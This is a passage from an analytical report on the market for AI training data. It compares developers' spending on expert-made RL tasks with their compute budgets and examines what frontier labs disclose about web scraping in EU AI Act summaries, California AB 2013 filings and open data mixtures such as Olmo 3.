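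A supplier with so few customers can lose business quickly. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Meta stopped working with Mercor after a data breach. Scale lost customers in 2025 when Meta bought 49 percent of it, because Meta's competitors no longer considered Scale neutral. Barber and Denain report that developers have also been doing more of this work themselves, partly to avoid suppliers' margins and to keep their plans secret.

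### How much developers spend in total

*Feeding the machine* gives the most widely quoted total for the market, over $10 billion in 2025. Dzieza and Field got the figure from investors and people in the industry, and wrote that no good statistics exist. Most of the money came from about five companies.

The suppliers' own revenue suggests a lower figure:

| Supplier | Reported revenue |
|---|---|
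| Scale AI | $2 billion expected for 2025, including its other software business |
| Surge AI | more than $1 billion in 2024 |
| Mercor | about $360 million in 2025 |
| Handshake AI | $150 million, annualised, in November 2025 |
| Micro1 | $100 million, annualised, in July 2025 |

*Mercor's figure follows from The Information's growth rate. The others are from* Feeding the machine.

Together these come to about $3.6 billion. The true total is higher, because Surge probably grew in 2025 and dozens of smaller suppliers are missing. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading developer spent roughly $1 billion a year, or $5 billion for five of them. The $10 billion figure could be right if it includes developers' own staff, but about $5 billion looks safer for purchases from outside suppliers.

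Reports about single developers should also be read with care. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the year from September 2025. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, an investor's analysis, estimates that Anthropic was spending only tens of millions of dollars a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. The amount discussed may have covered more kinds of work, or Anthropic may not have found enough good environments to buy.

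Chinese developers also buy from American suppliers. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* cites *Forbes* for a figure of $500 million a year for the six largest Chinese labs. Two entrepreneurs told *Forbes* they had heard the figure from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. The figure covers all kinds of data labelling, and nobody has published a separate amount for RL environments. Mercor evidently expects this business to grow. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that the company plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win Chinese customers.

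No comparable total for 2026 exists, but Mercor's growth suggests a large increase. If its revenue ran at an average annual rate of $2.5 billion in the second half, it would take in about $1.9 billion for the year, five times as much as in 2025. Some of that growth came from competitors' customers, so the whole market probably grew more slowly.

Even so, developers spend far more on compute. OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and RL environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, according to ForkLog. Barber and Denain estimate that it will spend about $19 billion on research compute in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure. OpenAI's planned spending on human-made data in 2025 was therefore about a tenth of its spending on research compute. If the data budget grows at a steady rate to $8 billion, it would reach about $1.5 billion in 2026, or 8 percent of that year's spending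 on research compute.

A data budget of $1 billion a year, or $250 million a quarter, is about 2.5 percent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. This percentage understates the data budget's relative size, because the $10 billion also paid for serving customers.

### Do these purchases show that scraping has lost its value?

A developer's data budget is a poor measure of which data it relies on most. Common Crawl spent $1.3 million in 2024, and most of its users paid nothing. A developer could get nearly all of its model's knowledge from Common Crawl's archive and still spend its entire data budget on lawyers and programmers, who charge for their work.

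Most of the purchases also serve post-training, for which web pages are a poor source. Microsoft AI (2026) reports that one of its reasoning models learned to reason and use software tools during RL. *RL Environments and RL for Science*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, notes that developers have to build most RL tasks from scratch.

Expert tasks also require a model that has already been pretrained. An untrained network produces random tokens and would never pass a legal task, however many attempts it made (the zero row of the success-rate table). Alibaba's model already passed 16 percent of the test tasks before Mercor's training, so it had successes to learn from. Better pretraining can raise that starting rate and make each purchased task more useful. In that case, a developer that buys more tasks has more reason to want good pretraining text.

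Mercor's results fit this division of labour. Training on its 1,928 tasks improved the models' performance on office work and on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. But scores on two tests of difficult academic questions, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA, didn't change by more than the margin of error. The training seems to have improved how the models used their existing knowledge, without adding much to it.

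Foody told *The Verge* that reinforcement learning has a "limited generalization radius", so developers need data for everything they want a model to do. His company profits if that is true, and the Terminal-Bench result suggests that some skills carry over. If he is right, though, expert tasks are a poor replacement for the web's variety, because a developer would have to commission them for each occupation.

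### Where bought data does replace scraped data

The best evidence that expert-made tasks can substitute for scraped text is OpenAI's history. According to SemiAnalysis, the company built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its improvements came from post-training and more RL compute. A developer in that position gains more from another thousand good tasks than from another trillion crawled tokens. But all of these models still depended on the text used to train GPT-4o, and SemiAnalysis adds that Google, Anthropic and xAI made significant gains from larger pretraining runs in the same period.

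Environments can also produce text for earlier stages of training. Barber and Denain report that developers save a model's successful attempts and use them as examples in mid-training, between pretraining and RL. If a model tries 50,000 new tasks a month, 64 times each, and writes 50,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 160 billion tokens a month. If a fifth of those tokens come from successful attempts, developers can keep 32 billion. By comparison, the new pages in Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl would yield about 84 billion tokens after a filter that keeps one in ten. Many attempts at the same task will be nearly identical, so the 32 billion tokens contain much less new information than the same amount of web text. But they record successful work step by step, which most crawled text does not.

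Scraping can also help make the tasks. Many coding tasks start with an existing software project as it was before someone fixed a bug, and use the project's own tests as the grader. Other tasks use questions from textbooks. The supplier charges for turning this material into a task that a model can attempt and a program can grade.

Private work records are a more direct substitute for scraped text. Public code shows the finished program, but a company's internal files may also show what went wrong during development and why the programmers chose one design over another. All Global News' *AI Data Access* reports that Mercor advertised for startup co-founders or technology chiefs who could provide access to a "substantial, production codebase", and that several had expressed interest. An AI developer with a limited budget for programming data might reasonably prefer such a codebase to another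 crawl of public code.

Foody argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. That is a reasonable defence for a banker who explains how to value a company, but a weak one if the banker copies a former employer's spreadsheets. A developer that trains on those spreadsheets takes the same kind of legal risk that ROSS took with its commissioned memos.

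## What frontier developers disclose about their data sources

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpacexAI (formerly xAI, the developer of Grok) all report in their own documents that they crawl the web and train on what they find. These companies are Mercor's biggest customers and can afford lawyers, programmers and licensed archives. If buying data had made scraping a waste of money, they should have been among the first to stop.

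### System cards and the European summaries

A system card is a report that a developer publishes with a new model. It mostly covers safety tests and usually has little on data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's data sources only as "diverse datasets". Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives more detail, listing public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, and naming the company's crawler, ClaudeBot. This passage rarely changes. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) found "no meaningful differences" in the card for the next version.

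The same companies disclose more in Europe, because the EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content. The five summaries compared here, all from 2026, are OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Claude Opus 5, Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* for the Gemini 3 Pro family, Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* for Muse Spark, and SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*.

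| Developer | Public web text | Licensed or private data | User data | Paid people | Synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Common Crawl, own crawler to May 2026 | partnerships, private datasets | ChatGPT and Codex | professionals and vendors | yes |
| Anthropic | Common Crawl, own crawler to July 2026 | both | chats and coding sessions, if users allow it | crowd workers | yes |
| Google | own crawlers, no separate dates | private datasets, no details of licences | Gemini chats | its own workforce | yes |
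| Meta | own crawlers to June 2026 | both | Facebook, Instagram and AI chats | outside vendors | yes |
| SpacexAI | own crawler to June 2026 | both | Grok chats, X posts, Cursor workflows | tutors and contractors | yes |

*From the European summaries, except that Anthropic mentions its crowd workers in the system card for Fable 5.1.*

OpenAI published its system card and European summary for GPT-6 Astra within about a day of each other, but named Common Crawl only in the summary. A vague system card is therefore not evidence that a developer has stopped scraping.

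These statements are fairly credible because companies have little reason to exaggerate how much they scrape when publishers might use the admission in court. They are also recent. Four of the five developers were still collecting pages in May 2026 or later, by which time Mercor was earning about $100 million a month.

OpenAI's answer about licences is the most useful for judging costs. OpenAI ticked neither "yes" nor "no" and explained that its partnerships may cover displaying articles to users and access to unpublished archives, which are among the extras that make news deals expensive. It added that it "does not pursue partnerships solely for access to publicly available data", which would include pages it could crawl.

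Anthropic reports one source that the others don't, "acquired physical texts". These presumably include the printed books it bought and scanned.

### What the European law asks for

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the template as a "common minimal baseline". Providers must give a size range for each type of content and describe six groups of sources: public datasets, private datasets (including licensed ones), crawled pages, user data, synthetic data, and anything else.

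The questions about crawling are the most detailed. The provider has to name its crawlers, explain how they behave, give the dates of collection and summarise the most important domains. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, by the advocacy group Open Future, quotes the rule as "the top 10% of domain names determined by the volume of content scraped". For a crawl of 30 million domains, the list would have 3 million names. Smaller companies can give a shorter list.

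The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's AI Office could enforce the duty from 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Several companies waited until enforcement was close to publish their training-content summaries. Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the European market in November 2025, but the first version of its summary is dated 2 July 2026. The first version of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers.

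The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, tracks compliance. Its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reports that the lab had found 39 summaries by 7 August. Its *GPAI Training Transparency* reports that the lab had found 80 by early December and thought another 46 models needed one. The AI Office is now investigating compliance.

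### What the summaries leave out

None of the five developers named the websites it crawled most. OpenAI listed types of site, such as research and patent repositories, legal resources and document-sharing services. Anthropic gave a similar list and added that its sources included .com, .org and .net addresses, which excludes few websites. Meta linked to a page about its crawlers. By August, the AI Accountability Lab had found no provider that named specific sites.

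Open Future had expected the lists to be nearly identical, because it thinks all the large developers train on roughly the same public text, but nobody can check this without the lists.

Other answers are too broad to be very useful. All five developers report more than 10 trillion tokens of text, the highest range on the form. *EU AI Act가 요구한 Gemini 3, Gemma 4의 학습 데이터 요약* (2026), a Korean article, gives Google's figure and notes that Google names no datasets. The range includes both 11 trillion and 100 trillion tokens, and training the 100-billion-parameter example model for one pass would cost $12.5 million on the smaller amount and $114 million on the larger. OpenAI and Anthropic name Common Crawl but not which of its crawls they used, so publishers can't check whether their pages were included.

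OpenAI gives the collection period for its crawled data as roughly March 2013 to May 2026, but the company was founded in December 2015. Either the earliest pages came from someone else's crawl, or the dates refer to something other than when OpenAI's crawler visited.

*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) sets out the AI Accountability Lab's method for grading such summaries. Each summary gets one grade for transparency and another for how useful it is to people who want to exercise their rights.

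| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 and 3.5 | B | C+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Grok 4.5 | C | C |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |
| Muse Spark | C | D+ |

The biggest gap for judging cost-effectiveness is that the form doesn't record how much data each source supplied. A developer fills in the same box whether a source supplied most of its tokens or a thousandth of them. Only SpacexAI ranks its sources, describing public internet data as the "primary source" of Grok 4.5's training. The form doesn't cover prices either.

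The summaries are good evidence that companies that can afford alternatives still scrape, but they can't show how much of a model's ability comes from scraped data. They also describe choices made while most scraped text was free, and a company might well drop many of the same pages if it had to pay for the rights.

A US court case produced a rare figure for how much training data a developer loses when publishers opt out. The Decoder's *Google uses publisher content to train AI despite opt-outs* reports that opt-outs had removed 80 billion tokens from Google DeepMind's training data, less than 1 percent of the 10 trillion or more tokens used to train Gemini 3 Pro. The opt-outs did not apply to Google's search division, which could still train its own AI on the pages.

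### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on their websites. It applies to systems released or substantially changed since the start of 2022 and offered to Californians, with exceptions for uses such as national security.

The law lists twelve things a developer has to disclose, including the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and the dates of collection. The list also covers whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data, whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

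California's AB 2013 has a more direct question about copyright than any on the European form, but it doesn't require developers to list the domains they scraped most. It sets no penalty of its own, so enforcement would probably rely on the state's general law against unfair business practices.

xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused to suspend it in March 2026. The company had been just as guarded elsewhere. In the Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, from a university project that scores developers on openness, it received no credit for naming its crawler. In its European summary eight months later, it gave the name as "xAI Web Crawler".

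### How much of a training mixture comes from crawls

Large developers used to publish how much of their training data came from each source. In its 2020 paper on GPT-3, OpenAI reported that 60 percent of the training text came from filtered Common Crawl pages and another 22 percent from pages that Reddit users had linked to. Meta's first Llama model, from 2023, got 82 percent of its text from two filtered versions of Common Crawl. Neither company publishes such a breakdown for its newest models, so recent figures have to come from more open developers.

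The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, published the full data mixture for Olmo 3 in late 2025. The table compares the text the institute had available with the text it used in the main stage of pretraining.

| Source | Available tokens | Tokens used | Share of mixture | Average uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl pages | 8,140 billion | 4,510 billion | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| PDFs, mostly scientific | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.8 |
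| Computer code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematics web pages | 34 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Scientific papers with formulas | 21 billion | 51 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.7 billion | 2.5 billion | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The mathematics pages also come from Common Crawl, so the share of crawled web pages is:

(4,510 billion + 152 billion) ÷ 5,930 billion = 79%

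The institute also collected the PDFs by crawling, so counting them brings the scraped share to 92 percent. The small sources matter more than their size suggests, as the last column shows. The institute left out much of its ordinary web text but used its mathematics pages between four and five times each, close to the limits on useful repetition that Li, Gu and colleagues later found.

The next stage, mid-training, used 100 billion tokens of much more carefully selected text. Ordinary crawled pages made up only 27 percent of it. Another 14 percent was questions, answers and flashcards that models wrote from web pages, Reddit posts and Wikipedia. Most of the rest was code, mathematics, worked reasoning and examples of following instructions. Post-training uses hardly any raw web pages.

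The share of crawled text falls in the later stage, but that stage is so small that crawled web pages still supply 78 percent of the tokens overall. At $1.14 per million tokens, compute for the example model would cost $6.8 million in the first stage and $114,000 in the second.

Nvidia also moved towards better sources late in training. It trained Nemotron 3 Nano on 23.5 trillion tokens chosen for variety, then on 1.5 trillion weighted towards high-quality text such as Wikipedia.

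A disclosure form can easily mislead, because a developer can answer "no" to the question about crawlers and still train mostly on scraped pages. Maynard notes in a comparison of the European summaries that the Swiss developers of Apertus said they ran no crawler of their own. But they got most of their text from filtered crawls such as FineWeb.

These mixtures probably overstate the share of crawled text at the largest developers. The Allen Institute and the Swiss universities have small budgets and want to release their data, so they have little use for secret archives or expensive expert work. OpenAI and Anthropic have their users' conversations and far more compute for generating synthetic text. Still, the figures show that a competitive open model can get most of its pretraining tokens from the web.

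### What the crawlers are for

AI companies also visit web pages for reasons other than training. OpenAI uses GPTBot to collect training text, OAI-SearchBot to build a search index and ChatGPT-User to fetch pages when a user asks for something. Anthropic divides its crawlers in the same way. Site owners can therefore allow one kind of visit and refuse another.

Cloudflare sorted a year of AI crawling by purpose in the summer of 2025:

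| Purpose | Share of AI crawler requests |
|---|---|
| Training | 80% |
| Search | 18% |
| Answering a user's request | 2% |

Cloudflare later reported that fetching web pages for users grew more than fifteenfold during 2025, though from a very low base. This growth fits the shift in licensing from training rights to live access.

Request counts are a poor measure of how much text a developer gains, because a training crawler may fetch the same page many times or save pages that a filter later rejects. Cloudflare also has to rely largely on what each company says its crawler is for, and a scraper that poses as an ordinary browser may not appear in its figures.

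Google is even harder to classify because it uses the same crawlers to fetch pages for its search index and for AI training. Publishers can refuse Gemini training through a setting called Google-Extended, but this controls only what Google may do with a page after fetching it. Once Google has fetched a page for search, keeping it for training therefore costs almost nothing extra. Other developers that build their own search indexes can save money in the same way, so they would still pay part of the cost of scraping if they stopped training on new pages.
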